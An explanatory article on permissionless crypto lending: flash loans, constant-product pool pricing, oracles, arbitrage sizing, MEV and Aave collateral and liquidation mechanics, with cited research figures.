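# Flash Loans and Permissionless Crypto Lending: Capital Without a Credit Check

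## Blockchains, smart contracts and what a lender normally checks

Decentralized finance (DeFi) is lending, trading and similar business that runs on smart contracts instead of through banks and brokers. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It holds assets and runs as written whenever anyone calls it. In its ideal form, DeFi is also permissionless, meaning that any account that meets the conditions in the code can use a service without anyone's approval. Some smart contracts lend to accounts, which may be controlled by a person, a company or a piece of software trading by itself. This raises the question of what software could borrow if no person or institution had to approve it.

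Such contracts held about $700 million at the start of 2020 and over $150 billion in April 2022, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Werner, Perez and colleagues (2021, with figures updated to 2022). The amount in lending protocols (a protocol is a set of contracts that together provide one service) peaked at $50 billion in early 2022, according to *DeFi lending*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aramonte, Doerr and colleagues (2022). Both counts predate the crypto crash of May 2022.

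### Identity, income and the courts

Economic theory offers two explanations for why lenders lend. They may know enough about a borrower's history to turn away people who are unlikely to repay, or they may be able to force repayment or seize collateral, which makes the borrower's identity less important. *Private credit in 129 countries* (Djankov, McLiesh and Shleifer, 2007) tested both explanations on data from 1978 to 2003. It scored each country's legal protection of secured creditors from 0 to 4, recorded whether the country had a credit registry, and compared both with private lending as a share of GDP. Strong creditor rights and registries were each associated with more lending. Lending also grew after countries made reforms in these areas, which is stronger evidence than the comparison between countries, since some other factor could explain why rich countries have good courts, registries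 and plenty of credit. Creditor rights mattered more in richer countries and registries in poorer ones.

A bank starts by identifying the customer. US federal regulations (eCFR) require it to obtain a name, an address and an identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. Guidance for bank examiners from the FDIC (2024), the US deposit insurer, adds that the bank's procedures must let it form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. These rules are meant to combat money laundering, not to make loans safe, but a lender also needs the borrower's name to look up a credit history or sue.

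The lender next checks whether the borrower can repay. A directive that applies from 20 November 2026 makes this check compulsory for many consumer loans in the European Union, and lenders must base it on accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). The directive does not cover home loans or credit above €100,000. Banks also use what Aramonte and colleagues call soft information, which they pick up over years of dealing with a client. If the borrower still defaults, the lender can go to court and have the debt enforced against wages or property.

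Software has no wages or date of birth, and it owns nothing in its own name that a court could seize. A company could pass the lender's checks and hand the money to a program, but the lender would then have checked the company, not the program.

### Accounts, keys and gas

Opening an account on Ethereum, the blockchain that held about half of DeFi's assets in Werner's count, requires much less. A program picks a random number as a private key, computes a public key from it, and computes the account's address from the public key. Nobody has to register, and *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's documentation, states that creating an account is free. Whoever holds the private key can sign for the account. The signature proves that the key's holder ordered a payment, but it does not reveal who or what that holder is.

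This kind of account is pseudonymous. Its address and transaction history are public, but the history is a poor substitute for a credit record because a borrower who defaults can abandon the address and open another within seconds. A clean history is therefore weak evidence that the borrower will repay, and a default damages only the record of an address the borrower no longer uses. The lender also has no one to sue, because the address doesn't identify its owner.

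An account acts by sending a transaction, a signed instruction that the network carries out and records. Every transaction costs a fee. Ethereum measures computation in units of gas, and the sender pays

fee = gas used × (base fee + tip).

The protocol sets the base fee from how full the previous block of transactions was, and changes it by at most 12.5% from one block to the next. The tip goes to the validator, the operator who adds the block to the chain. Both are priced in gwei, a billionth of an ether (ETH), the network's own currency. *Gas and fees*, from the same documentation, gives the example of a plain transfer, which uses 21,000 units of gas. At a base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2 gwei per unit, the transfer costs 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH.

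These fees were once an obstacle but have nearly vanished. Dwellir's *ethereum gas fees explained*, a vendor's guide and a rough source, puts a simple transfer at about $0.002 on 3 November 2026. Borrowing takes more computation. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) examined several thousand uncollateralized loans and found transactions that used over 4 million units of gas, some 190 times as much as a transfer. At Dwellir's price, that comes to roughly 40 cents. The borrower needs this amount in ether beforehand, so an empty account cannot start.

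A transaction can contain many steps, and it is atomic, meaning that either all the steps take effect or none does. A contract's code can include a condition that cancels the whole transaction. The ledger then stays as it was, except that the sender still pays the fee.

### Contracts, tokens and pools

*Introduction to smart contracts* credits the computer scientist Nick Szabo with the usual comparison for a smart contract, a vending machine, which takes money and a selection and dispenses a snack without a shopkeeper. Anyone can write a contract and publish it by paying the gas fee. Contracts can call one another inside a single atomic transaction, so an account can borrow from one protocol, trade on another and repay the first in one step. An outside account must send the transaction that triggers a contract, so protocols that need regular upkeep, such as closing weak loans, pay outsiders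 to do it.

A token is an asset recorded in a smart contract, essentially as an entry in a table of addresses and balances with rules for changing them. Some tokens represent an asset that exists elsewhere, as WBTC represents bitcoin on Ethereum. Governance tokens give their holders votes on a protocol's rules or funds. Stablecoins are meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. Some, such as USDT, are issued by a company that users have to trust, while others are backed by crypto collateral held in smart contracts. According to Aramonte and colleagues, the typical DeFi loan pays out stablecoins against a riskier cryptoasset, so the debt stays fixed in dollars while the collateral's value moves with the market.

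The money to lend comes from liquidity pools, where many depositors place assets in one contract for others to use. In a lending pool, borrowers pay interest at a rate that depends on loan demand and the pool's size. In a trading pool, users swap one token for another, and the pool acts as an automated market maker, setting its price by a formula based on the assets it holds. *Optimal execution on Uniswap v2/v3 under transient price impact* (Baude, Challet and Muni Toke, 2026) reports that trading pools held $25 billion in September 2025, with average daily trading of $12.5 billion. About $6 billion of the deposits were in Uniswap, whose formula became the standard example.

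### What a trade does to a pool's price

The formula is the constant-product rule. If a pool holds an amount x of one token and y of another, every trade must leave

x · y = k

unchanged, apart from fees. The pool's quoted price for the second token, in units of the first, is x/y.

Suppose a trader pays in an amount a of the first token and receives b of the second. The rule requires (x + a)(y − b) = xy, so b = ya/(x + a). The trader's average price is a/b = (x + a)/y, which is the starting price multiplied by (1 + a/x). After the trade, the pool quotes an even higher price, equal to the starting price multiplied by (1 + a/x)². Both percentage increases depend only on the size of the trade relative to the pool.

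Qin and colleagues give an example with easy numbers. A pool holds 10 ETH and 10 WBTC, so the starting price is 1 ETH per WBTC. (The real prices are nowhere near equal.) A trader who pays in 10 ETH might hope for 10 WBTC and gets 5, because 20 × 5 is again 100. The average price is 2 ETH, twice the starting price. The formulas in Baude and colleagues add that the pool now quotes 4 ETH per WBTC. For other trades against the same pool, still without fees, the rule gives:

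| ETH paid in | WBTC received | Average price (ETH) | Price quoted afterwards (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 4 | 16 |

Qin and colleagues define slippage as the gap between the starting price and the average price, which is 100% in their example. Uniswap's glossary instead defines slippage as the price movement between when a trader submits a transaction and when it executes, and calls the effect of the trader's own order on the price "price impact". Qin's sense is the relevant one for large borrowed sums, because nobody else can trade between the steps of an atomic transaction, so the borrower causes all the price movement.

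Slippage limits what borrowed money can buy. A trader who spends ten million dollars in a pool that holds five million receives assets worth much less than ten million. The same arithmetic also creates a risk. If the trader in the example sells the 5 WBTC straight back, the rule returns exactly the 10 ETH, before fees. A trader can therefore push a pool's price to four times its starting level and bring it back down while paying only the fees, provided that nobody else trades in between.

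In newer pools, such as those in versions 3 and 4 of Uniswap, each depositor chooses a price range and the rule applies within that range. The same deposits can therefore absorb a larger trade near the current price, but can then run out abruptly.

### Where a contract gets its prices

A lending contract needs the value of the collateral, but it can't look up anything outside the blockchain. As *Oracles* explains, every computer on the network has to reach the same result from the same transaction. If each one looked up the price of ether on a website, a moment apart, they would get different answers and would no longer agree on the ledger. Somebody therefore has to write the price onto the blockchain first, and the source from which a contract reads it is called a price oracle.

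One design relies on reporters who submit market prices. According to the documentation for Maker, a protocol that issues a stablecoin against collateral, a contract takes the median of these reports, so a few false ones cannot move the price far. Using a single reporter is simpler, but whoever controls that reporter controls the price. Aramonte and colleagues point out that there were no clear rules for how protocols vet or reward the people who supply the data.

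The other design reads the price without reporters, from a trading pool that is publicly visible on the blockchain. Qin and colleagues describe this as a common method in 2020 and warn that borrowed money can distort the price. A lending contract that took its price from the small pool above just after the 10 ETH trade would value WBTC at four times the price everywhere else.

### Two substitutes and three measures

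Permissionless lenders cannot rely on names, incomes or courts, so they use two conditions that code can enforce. Werner and colleagues classify the loans by these conditions. A flash loan needs no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction, or the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. An over-collateralized loan can last as long as the borrower likes, but the borrower must first lock up assets worth more than the loan. Aramonte and colleagues found typical minimums of 120% to 150%. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay the debt and take collateral at a discount.

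In Djankov and colleagues' terms, both conditions rely on creditor power alone, with no information about the borrower. Aramonte and colleagues call anonymity in DeFi lending "financial development in reverse", because lending against collateral serves people who already own assets. That criticism seems right for credit to households and small firms. It applies less to flash loans, which reach borrowers who own almost nothing, though only for the length of one transaction.

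How much a borrower "gets" therefore depends on what one counts, and there are three quantities to keep apart.

A flash loan provides money for the duration of one transaction. The size of the pool limits how much someone can borrow, and the borrower's own wealth hardly matters. By the end of the transaction, the money is back with the lender.

Exposure held with debt is a position that an account keeps over time and funds partly with borrowed money. Aramonte and colleagues describe a borrower who posts $100 of crypto to borrow $80 of stablecoins, then posts the stablecoins to borrow $60 of another cryptoasset. Counting the locked collateral, the position contains $240 of assets against $140 of debt. In a simpler case, the borrower posts $100 of ether, borrows $80 and spends it on more ether. With $180 of exposure, the borrower loses $18 if the price falls 10%, instead of $10 without the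 loan.

Net capital is what the borrower owns after repaying every debt. Borrowing alone does not change it, so in both examples it is still the $100 the borrower had before the first loan. A profitable trade with the borrowed money increases it, and so does defaulting on a loan whose collateral is worth less than the price the contract uses. For example, someone who pledges tokens worth $50 that an oracle prices at $150, borrows $100 and never repays gains $50 at the expense of the pool's depositors.

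## Flash loans and the arbitrage they pay for

The lender's contract checks only that a flash loan is repaid within the same transaction. Borrowers need a smart contract to take out the loan, because an ordinary account can sign instructions but cannot run code while it holds the funds. Writing that contract takes programming skill, and deploying it costs some gas.

### Inside the transaction

The documentation of Aave, one of the largest DeFi lenders, describes the following sequence:

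1. The borrower's account sends a transaction that asks Aave's pool contract for an amount of a token and gives the address of the borrower's contract.
2. The pool contract transfers the tokens to the borrower's contract.
3. The pool contract calls a function in the borrower's contract, which runs whatever operations its author put there, such as trades on several exchanges.
4. When that function has finished, the pool contract withdraws the loan plus the fee from the borrower's contract, which must have given permission for the withdrawal.
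5. If the balance is too small or the permission is missing, the transaction reverts, meaning that the blockchain cancels every step in it.

The borrower cannot keep the money because of how the third step works. The lender's function is still unfinished when the borrower's code starts, and it resumes when that code returns control, so the transaction can succeed only if the lender's withdrawal does.

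Suppose a contract borrows $1 million and loses $10,000 of it on a bad trade. The lender can't withdraw the full repayment, so the blockchain reverses both the trade and the loan, returning the exchange's tokens and the lender's $1 million. If the borrower's contract has another $10,000 and enough for the fee, it can repay the loan, and the transaction goes through with the borrower bearing the loss. The lender gets its money back in both cases, whatever the size of the loan, so it has no reason to keep loans small or ask who is borrowing.

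Faulty code remains a risk, and Qin and colleagues name it as the only exception to their claim that the lender bears no default risk. ERC-3156, an Ethereum technical standard for flash loans, describes one such fault. Anyone can start a loan and name somebody else's account as the recipient. If that account had earlier allowed the lender's contract to withdraw its tokens, a carelessly written contract would send the loan there, take it back, and collect the fee from an owner who never asked for a loan. Enough repetitions would empty the account. The standard therefore requires the lender's contract to cancel the whole transaction unless the recipient's code returns an agreed value, which an account without flash loan code cannot do. Borrowers are also at risk, so Aave tells developers never to leave funds on the contract that receives their loans, where an attacker could misuse them.

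A failed attempt still costs gas, because the network's computers have to run the steps leading up to the one that fails. Mandin (2025), in *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*, a Bank of Canada discussion paper, explains that the failed transaction also takes up space in the block. The borrower owes the lender's fee only if the loan succeeds.

Gas costs vary by network. In *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei (2023) found that gas fees for Aave's flash loans on Ethereum were roughly 15 times those of the average transaction on the same day. Mandin found a median gas cost of only $0.03 across 11 blockchains, most of them much cheaper than Ethereum. On the cheaper networks, a program can therefore risk just a few cents on a trade if it includes its own condition that cancels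 everything unless the trade makes a profit.

### From Marble to Aave

In July 2018, before any flash loan had been made, Max Wolff of Marble, a start-up that marketed itself as a smart contract bank, proposed what he called "flash lending". The only use he had in mind was arbitrage, which means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it costs more. Mandin credits Marble with the idea but says others were the first to make it work.

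Some protocols allowed flash loans without listing them as a feature. *Flashot* (Cao, Zou and Cheng, 2021) dates these implicit offers to 2019. dYdX, a platform for lending and for trading with borrowed money, offered them almost by accident. According to *Towards A First Step to Understand Flash Loan and Its Applications* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), it had no flash loan function, but its contract let a user combine several actions in one transaction. A user who chose "withdraw", then "run my code", then "deposit" had in effect taken a flash loan. *Flashot* gives the price as 2 wei (a wei is a billionth of a gwei).

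Aave turned this into an advertised product. It published its contract on 8 January 2020, and the first loan followed on 17 January, for $33.10 in the stablecoin Dai. Mandin takes it to have funded an arbitrage trade. Mandin dates dYdX's flash loans to the months after Aave's launch, but Cao gives an earlier date. Both may be describing the same feature, which has no clear starting date because nobody announced it. By September 2020, according to Qin and colleagues, anyone could borrow from more than $1 billion in Aave's pools if they could repay within the transaction.

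### Pool loans, flash swaps and flash mints

Aave's version is a pool loan, which comes from a lending pool and must be repaid in the same token. ERC-3156 defines a standard interface for such loans, with three functions that report the largest loan available in a given token, report the fee, and make the loan. A program can compare offers from lenders that follow the standard without a person reading the terms. But adoption is patchy. Aave and Morpho, another large lending protocol, use their own function names, and a later Ethereum proposal, ERC-7399, is another attempt to let borrowers switch lenders without rewriting code.

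In a flash swap, the borrower takes one of a trading pool's tokens and pays afterwards in either token. Uniswap V2 introduced flash swaps in 2020 and makes them with the same function that handles ordinary trades. At the end, the pool applies the constant-product rule by checking that x · y has not fallen. Flash swaps suit arbitrage well because a program can take tokens from the pool where they are cheap, sell them elsewhere and pay the pool out of the proceeds, which makes the loan and the purchase a single step.

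In a flash mint, the issuer of a token creates new units for the borrower and destroys them on repayment. The loan needs no depositors, so the size of a pool doesn't limit it. The best-known case is Dai, whose issuer MakerDAO now operates as Sky. According to Sky's *Dai Flash Mint*, token holders vote on the fee and on the maximum that a single transaction can create. In *Lower the Flash Mint Fee (toll) to 0%* (2021), MakerDAO put to a vote a cut in the fee from 0.05% to zero, and in *MOMC Parameter Changes, GUSD PSM tout Decrease, CES MKR Transfer* (2023), it proposed a ceiling of 500 million Dai. A reference page from Spark lists a zero fee and a ceiling of 500 million Dai as the current values. Without a ceiling, the only limit would be the largest number that the contract can store, and according to ERC-3156, other contracts would then need protection against amounts too large for their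 arithmetic.

Aave's *Flash Loans* lists a fee of 0.07% for the protocol's second version and 0.05% for the third, down from the 0.09% that Qin and colleagues recorded in 2020. Aave's newer documentation adds that 0.05% is the launch fee and that a governance vote can change it. Morpho's *Free Flash Loans* describes a loan that draws on all the protocol's markets at once, and Morpho's *Flash Loans* says the borrower must return only the amount borrowed. Enso, whose software connects programs to DeFi protocols, lists the fees for Uniswap's third version. The last column of the table shows the cost of borrowing $1 million.

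| Source of the loan | Fee | Limit on the loan | Fee on $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave V3 | 0.05% at launch | tokens in Aave's pool | $500 |
| Morpho | none | tokens in all Morpho markets on that blockchain | $0 |
| Uniswap V2 | 0.3% | tokens in the trading pool | $3,000 |
| Uniswap V3 | 0.05%, 0.3% or 1%, depending on the pool | tokens in the trading pool | $500 to $10,000 |
| Dai flash mint | none | 500 million Dai | $0 |

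Mandin argues that lenders can offer flash loans for free because the loans cost them nothing to make. The borrower pays the gas, and the pool holds the same amount after the transaction as before, so depositors don't give up any other use of their money. Competition then pushes the fee towards zero. Of the 93 lenders in Mandin's data, 18 never charged a fee, and fees overall came to about 0.003% of the money lent. They still totalled more than $90 million by January 2025. Roughly a third of that came from loans that funded known attacks, and without those loans the total is about $60 million.

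The amount available is harder to state than the fee because it changes with every deposit, withdrawal and ordinary loan. According to Mandin, Aave held over $20 billion in early 2025, but that was spread across eight blockchains, and a transaction runs on only one of them. Money already lent out is also unavailable until borrowers repay it, and Morpho put active loans across all lending protocols at about $25 billion in May 2026. The largest loan in Saggers and colleagues' data, $2.1 billion from Aave in October 2021, is a better guide to how much one transaction can borrow.

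### Millions of loans, most of them small

Qin and colleagues found 5,616 flash loans from Aave between 8 January and 20 September 2020. Dai was the most popular currency, with $447 million borrowed. Wang and colleagues found 76,303 flash loan transactions from three lenders on Ethereum up to the end of January 2021, of which about 25,000 used dYdX and over 15,000 used Aave. Saggers and colleagues collected 60,000 Aave transactions up to 2023. The five most borrowed tokens were three stablecoins and versions of bitcoin and ether, as one would expect of borrowers who need a steady price and a deep market.

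These counts cover one to three lenders on a single blockchain. Mandin's count, the newest full one, covers 11 blockchains from 2020 to January 2025. It includes nearly 24 million flash loans worth over $3 trillion in total. About 10 million of the loans and $2 trillion of the value are from 2024.

The trillions measure turnover and are a poor guide to how much money was available at any moment. Each loan lasted for one transaction, so a pool of $1 billion that lends its full balance a thousand times adds $1 trillion to the total. Averages are also misleading, because a small number of enormous loans produces most of the total. The mean loan was over $3 million on Ethereum and about $40,000 on Optimism, the network with the next highest figure, but the median loan for arbitrage was around $100 or less.

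Over 75% of the loans paid for arbitrage. Others paid for wash trading (trading with oneself to make a market look busy), exchanging one kind of collateral for another, or liquidating other people's weak loans. Mandin sorted the loans by the contracts each transaction touched. A transaction that made at least two swaps and touched only trading contracts counted as arbitrage, and one that used a single pool counted as wash trading. The method doesn't account for whether a trade made money, so the 75% includes some trades that broke even or lost money.

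More than 13% of the loans fit no category. They were unusually large, closer in size to the loans behind attacks than to those used for ordinary arbitrage, and Mandin suspects that many funded attacks that never made the news. This is a guess, though four of the five largest Aave loans that Saggers and colleagues list did fund attacks.

### How much to borrow

Qin and colleagues describe an arbitrage trade from 31 July 2020, in which a program borrowed 2.048 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin. It exchanged the USDC for Dai in one pool on Curve, an exchange that specialises in stablecoins, then exchanged the Dai back into USDC in another Curve pool, where Dai was worth slightly more. After repaying the loan, it had 16,182 USDC left, a gain of 0.79% on the amount borrowed.

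A trader with $2 million could have made the same two exchanges without a loan. Making them in one atomic transaction also removes the risk that prices move between the purchase and the sale. To measure that risk, Qin and colleagues used 6.4 million past transactions to simulate arbitrage with other people's trades between the two exchanges. After 5,000 intervening transactions, the expected reward in one market had fallen by $123 on average, but the spread around that average was $1,375, so the main danger was an occasional large loss. In a second, quieter market, the average fall was $1.77.

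Large as the July loan was, borrowing still more would not have kept adding to the profit. The constant-product rule shows why. (Curve's pools use a flatter formula, so they can absorb larger trades, but the principle is the same.) Let the cheaper of two pools hold x₁ dollars and y₁ tokens, and the dearer one x₂ dollars and y₂ tokens. A program borrows a dollars and spends them in the cheaper pool, where it receives

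b = y₁a / (x₁ + a)

tokens. It sells these in the dearer pool for x₂b / (y₂ + b) dollars and repays the loan. Putting the first expression into the second gives the profit, before any fees:

P(a) = x₂y₁a / (x₁y₂ + (y₁ + y₂)a) − a.

The first term is the money that comes back from the second pool, and it grows more and more slowly as the loan gets larger. The second term is the repayment, which grows by a dollar for every dollar borrowed. Profit is highest where one more borrowed dollar brings back exactly one dollar, so the slope of the first term must equal 1:

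x₁x₂y₁y₂ / (x₁y₂ + (y₁ + y₂)a)² = 1.

Solving for a gives the best loan:

a = (√(x₁x₂y₁y₂) − x₁y₂) / (y₁ + y₂).

Suppose pool A holds $1,000,000 and 1,000 tokens, and pool B holds $1,210,000 and 1,000 tokens. The token costs $1,000 in A and $1,210 in B, which is a very wide gap. The formula gives a best loan of $50,000. With it, the program buys 47.6 tokens in A and sells them in B for $55,000. Other loans do worse:

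| Loan | Money back from pool B | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $11,863 | $1,863 |
| $25,000 | $28,810 | $3,810 |
| $50,000 | $55,000 | $5,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,833 | $833 |
| $105,000 | $105,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $172,857 | −$27,143 |
| $1,000,000 | $403,333 | −$596,667 |

After the $50,000 trade, the token's price is $1,102.50 in both pools. A program that borrows $100,000 keeps buying in A after the token has become more expensive there than in B, and loses most of what it gained on the first $50,000. Someone who borrowed $1 million would end up with $403,333 and could not repay the loan, so the blockchain would cancel the transaction.

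When both pools hold the same number of tokens, the highest possible profit simplifies to

x₁(r − 1)² / 2, where r = √(x₂/x₁).

In the example r is 1.1, which again gives $5,000. Pools twice as deep would double the profit. The price gap has a stronger effect, because halving a small gap cuts the profit to about a quarter. With a 2% gap between the same two pools, the best loan is just under $5,000 and earns about $50. Exchange fees take a larger share of the profit when the gap is small. If each pool charged 0.3%, the fees would take about $300 of the $5,000 in the main example, but they would cut the $50 to about $24. With those fees, a gap below about 0.6% would not be worth trading. Programs close wide gaps quickly, so most remaining gaps are small, which fits Mandin's median loan of around $100.

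Market depth therefore sets the profit, and being able to borrow a billion dollars adds nothing once the gap calls for $50,000.

Borrowing is not always the cheapest way to pay for such a trade. In a simple model by Mandin, traders who use their own money give up interest every day, including days when no opportunity appears, while users of flash loans pay only when they trade. With interest at 4% a year, idle money costs about 0.011% a day. If Aave charges 0.05% per loan and gas is negligible, the loan is cheaper for someone who uses the money on fewer than about one day in five. Someone who trades more often saves by holding the money. Gas also favors holding the money, since on Ethereum the loan itself typically accounts for 60% to 90% of the gas that a flash loan transaction uses. Free loans on networks with low gas fees make borrowing more attractive again, and a program with no money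 of its own has to borrow.

### Who keeps the profit

Pool balances are public, so any program can work out the best loan, and flash loans let any program take it. Many programs will find the same $5,000 at the same moment. The first transaction to run takes the money and levels the prices, so the others cancel. The winner therefore depends on the order of transactions within a block, and whoever sets that order can charge for a good place. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the most a block's producer can earn by including, leaving out or reordering transactions, on top of the standard reward and gas. A producer can also copy a profitable trade from the queue of pending transactions and put its own version first. Mandin points out that flash loans make this easier too, because the producer doesn't need the capital for the trade it copies.

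*Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) described how programs on Ethereum competed for arbitrage before flash loans were available. They bid openly against each other, raising the gas price they offered so that their trades would go first. Across 138,948 trades that brought the trader pure gain, the winning program kept a median of 65% of the opportunity's value after estimated costs.

Programs later began sending their trades privately to miners, the operators who ordered Ethereum's transactions at the time, so that rivals could not see and outbid them. *An Empirical Study on Ethereum Private Transactions and the Security Implications* (2022) examined 7.4 million private transactions from one year and found about 1.1 million arbitrage trades among them. Miners could still see these trades and charge for including them, and they received about 40% of the profits through transaction fees and direct payments.

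Since then, validators have replaced miners on Ethereum, and most of them rely on specialised firms called builders to assemble blocks. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) found that two leading arbitrage firms, SCP and Wintermute, kept only 10% to 15% of their trading revenue and passed nearly 90% to builders that belong to the same businesses as the traders. SCP's builder kept a sizable share of this money instead of passing it to the validator, and earned about six times as much as the trading side.

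These figures cover different kinds of trade, so they do not form a trend. The SCP and Wintermute trades have one half on a centralised exchange, outside the blockchain, so a flash loan could not have funded them. None of the measurements covers only trades that flash loans funded, but they give a rough range for what an independent program could keep. At the median in *Flash Boys 2.0*, it would keep $3,250 of the $5,000 in the example. If it gave up the same share as SCP and Wintermute, without owning a builder that gets the money back, it would keep $500 to $750.

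The number of competitors is also uncertain. Mandin calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of the competitors' percentage shares. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and ten firms of equal size score 1,000. For flash loan arbitrage on Ethereum and Polygon, the index has been below 1,000 since January 2022, which suggests many competitors. But the calculation counts each address as a separate trader, and one trader can run any number of addresses, so the true concentration may be higher. On Arbitrum and BNB, the index was rising towards the end of the data.

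*MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that a small group of builders made 87% of all builder-produced blocks on BNB's blockchain. A new arbitrage program there can borrow on the same terms as everyone else, but it depends on those few builders for its place in the transaction order.

Where transactions are cheap, arbitrage programs compete by making constant attempts. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) studied networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and then record them on it. On Optimism, programs looking for arbitrage used 55% of all gas in the first quarter of 2025, most of it on checking pools without making a trade. On Arbitrum and Ethereum itself, a substantial share of these programs' gas went to transactions that reverted. A failed attempt may cost only a few cents, but a program that fails thousands of times a day has to recover those costs from its successful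 trades.

Mandin expects flash loans to increase competition in arbitrage because they let in traders without capital. That seems right, and it also means that access to money gives no one an advantage. The remaining profit goes to traders who find a price gap first or have a better way to get their transactions into the block. Mandin concludes that flash loan users are highly sophisticated, because they must write their own contracts and scan the markets in real time. Both tasks require programming skills, which lenders don't check.

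### What the money cannot pay for

A flash loan can only fund what happens within its transaction. A program can't use one to buy a token and wait a day for the price to rise. It also can't use the money on another blockchain or a centralised exchange, because the proceeds would arrive too late for the repayment check.

The same goes for things outside the blockchain, such as computing time or someone's work. If a program sent $1,000 of its loan to a hosting company, it would be $1,000 short at the repayment check, and the transaction would be cancelled, undoing the payment before the company had delivered anything. The payment stands only if a trade made with the loan has earned at least $1,000 in the same transaction, so that the program pays the company out of its profit.

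A flash loan can have effects that last after it is repaid. ERC-3156 gives the hypothetical example of a lending protocol that sets its fixed interest rate according to how much money it holds. A borrower flash-mints an enormous sum and deposits it, which pushes the rate almost to zero. The borrower then takes an ordinary loan at that rate, against real collateral, and withdraws the deposit to repay the flash mint. After the transaction ends, the borrower still has the ordinary loan at the near-zero rate. The standard recommends a minimum interest rate and a rule that adjusts the rate when large sums pass through briefly.

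Aave does let a borrower keep the borrowed money by turning the flash loan into a lasting debt before the transaction ends. The contract allows this only if the account has enough collateral to support the debt, or if another account with collateral has agreed to back it. Otherwise the transaction reverts, as it does with any other unpaid flash loan.

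## Borrowing against collateral

A single loan on Aave is enough to show how lasting debt against collateral works.

### From deposit to repayment

A borrower deposits $10,000 of ether in Aave's pool and receives tokens that record the claim and grow in number as interest comes in. The borrower can then use the deposit as collateral for a loan in a different asset, such as $6,000 in a dollar stablecoin. Two percentages limit the loan, and both depend on the type of collateral. The loan-to-value limit caps the amount at the time of borrowing, so a 75% limit would allow a loan of up to $7,500 against this deposit. The liquidation threshold applies afterwards and sets the point at which outsiders may close the loan. It is higher than the loan-to-value limit, so even someone who borrows the maximum has a little room before liquidation.

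Aave measures this room with a number called the health factor:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt.

If the account has pledged several assets, the threshold is their average, weighted by value. Aave's *Health Factor* uses the same amounts as the loan above, with a threshold of 80%, which gives 8,000/6,000, or 1.33. Liquidation becomes possible when the factor drops below 1, which here means when the ether is worth less than $7,500. For a debt in dollars, the price fall that brings the factor down to 1 is

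1 − 1/(health factor),

or 25% in this case.

The loan has no due date and no instalments. The borrower can repay some or all of it at any time and then withdraw the ether. Until then, the borrower can send the stablecoins anywhere, including to an exchange that converts them to ordinary dollars. A program could use them to pay a hosting company, which it can't do with the principal of a flash loan. But it must already own $10,000 of ether to borrow $6,000.

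### An interest rate set by formula

Nobody negotiates the interest rate. The contract calculates it from the pool's utilization U, the share of the pool that borrowers have taken out. Aave uses a line with a kink at an "optimal" utilization U*:

R = R₀ + s₁ · U/U* when U is at most U*,

R = R₀ + s₁ + s₂ · (U − U*)/(1 − U*) when U is above U*.

R₀ is a base rate, and s₁ and s₂ set how steeply the rate climbs before and after the kink. With a base rate of zero, s₁ = 4%, s₂ = 20% and the kink at 90%, borrowers pay:

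| Share of the pool lent out | Yearly interest rate |
|---|---|
| 45% | 2% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 14% |
| 99% | 22% |
| 100% | 24% |

The steep part of the interest rate curve protects depositors, who can withdraw only what is still in the pool. When little is left, the high rate gives borrowers a reason to repay and attracts new deposits. The protocol keeps a share of the interest and spreads the rest over all deposits, including those not lent out. If it keeps a tenth, depositors earn 3.24% when the borrowing rate is 4% and utilization is 90%.

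Interest adds to the debt and so slowly lowers the health factor. At 4% a year and a constant ether price, the $6,000 loan would take more than seven years to reach $8,000, when liquidation begins.

Chiu and Danisman (2026), in the Bank of Canada paper *DeFi Lending: Returns, Leverage, and Liquidation Risk*, examined transactions on version 3 of Aave on Ethereum from January 2023 to May 2025. Ether and two dollar stablecoins, USDT and USDC, made up about 85% of borrowing. Borrowers had taken out around 80% of the two stablecoin pools, but only 5% of the pools for the two most popular forms of staked ether. People mostly deposit these staked tokens to borrow something else.

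### Liquidation and the liquidator's profit

If ether falls 26%, the collateral is worth $7,400 and the health factor is 0.987. Anyone can then repay part of the debt and take ether of the same value plus a bonus, in effect buying it at a discount. In Aave's third version (V3), a liquidator can repay up to half the debt if the health factor is above 0.95 and both the debt and the collateral are worth at least $2,000. Otherwise, the liquidator can repay all of it.

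With a 5% bonus, a liquidator who repays $3,000 receives ether worth $3,150. The borrower is left with $4,250 of ether and $3,000 of debt, which brings the health factor back up to 1.13. The bonus reduces the borrower's own stake by $150, from $1,400 to $1,250. *Measuring DeFi Risk* (2026) points out that a borrower who expects liquidation is often better off closing the loan early than paying the bonus.

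The liquidator needs $3,000 of the borrowed stablecoin to do this, a requirement described in Aave's older developer guide. The liquidator's program can get the money through a flash loan. It borrows the $3,000, repays the debt, receives the ether, sells enough of it to return the loan, and keeps the rest. At Aave's fee of 0.05%, the loan costs $1.50, leaving $148.50 before trading costs and gas.

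Trading costs are the main limit, because a liquidator using a flash loan has to sell the collateral straight away. In a constant-product pool, selling ether worth s at the starting price brings in only s/(1 + s/x), where x is the value of the ether already in the pool. With a 5% bonus, and ignoring fees, the liquidator breaks even when s is 5% of x. A bigger liquidation needs several pools, or a liquidator with enough money to hold the ether. During a crash, many liquidators are selling into the same pools.

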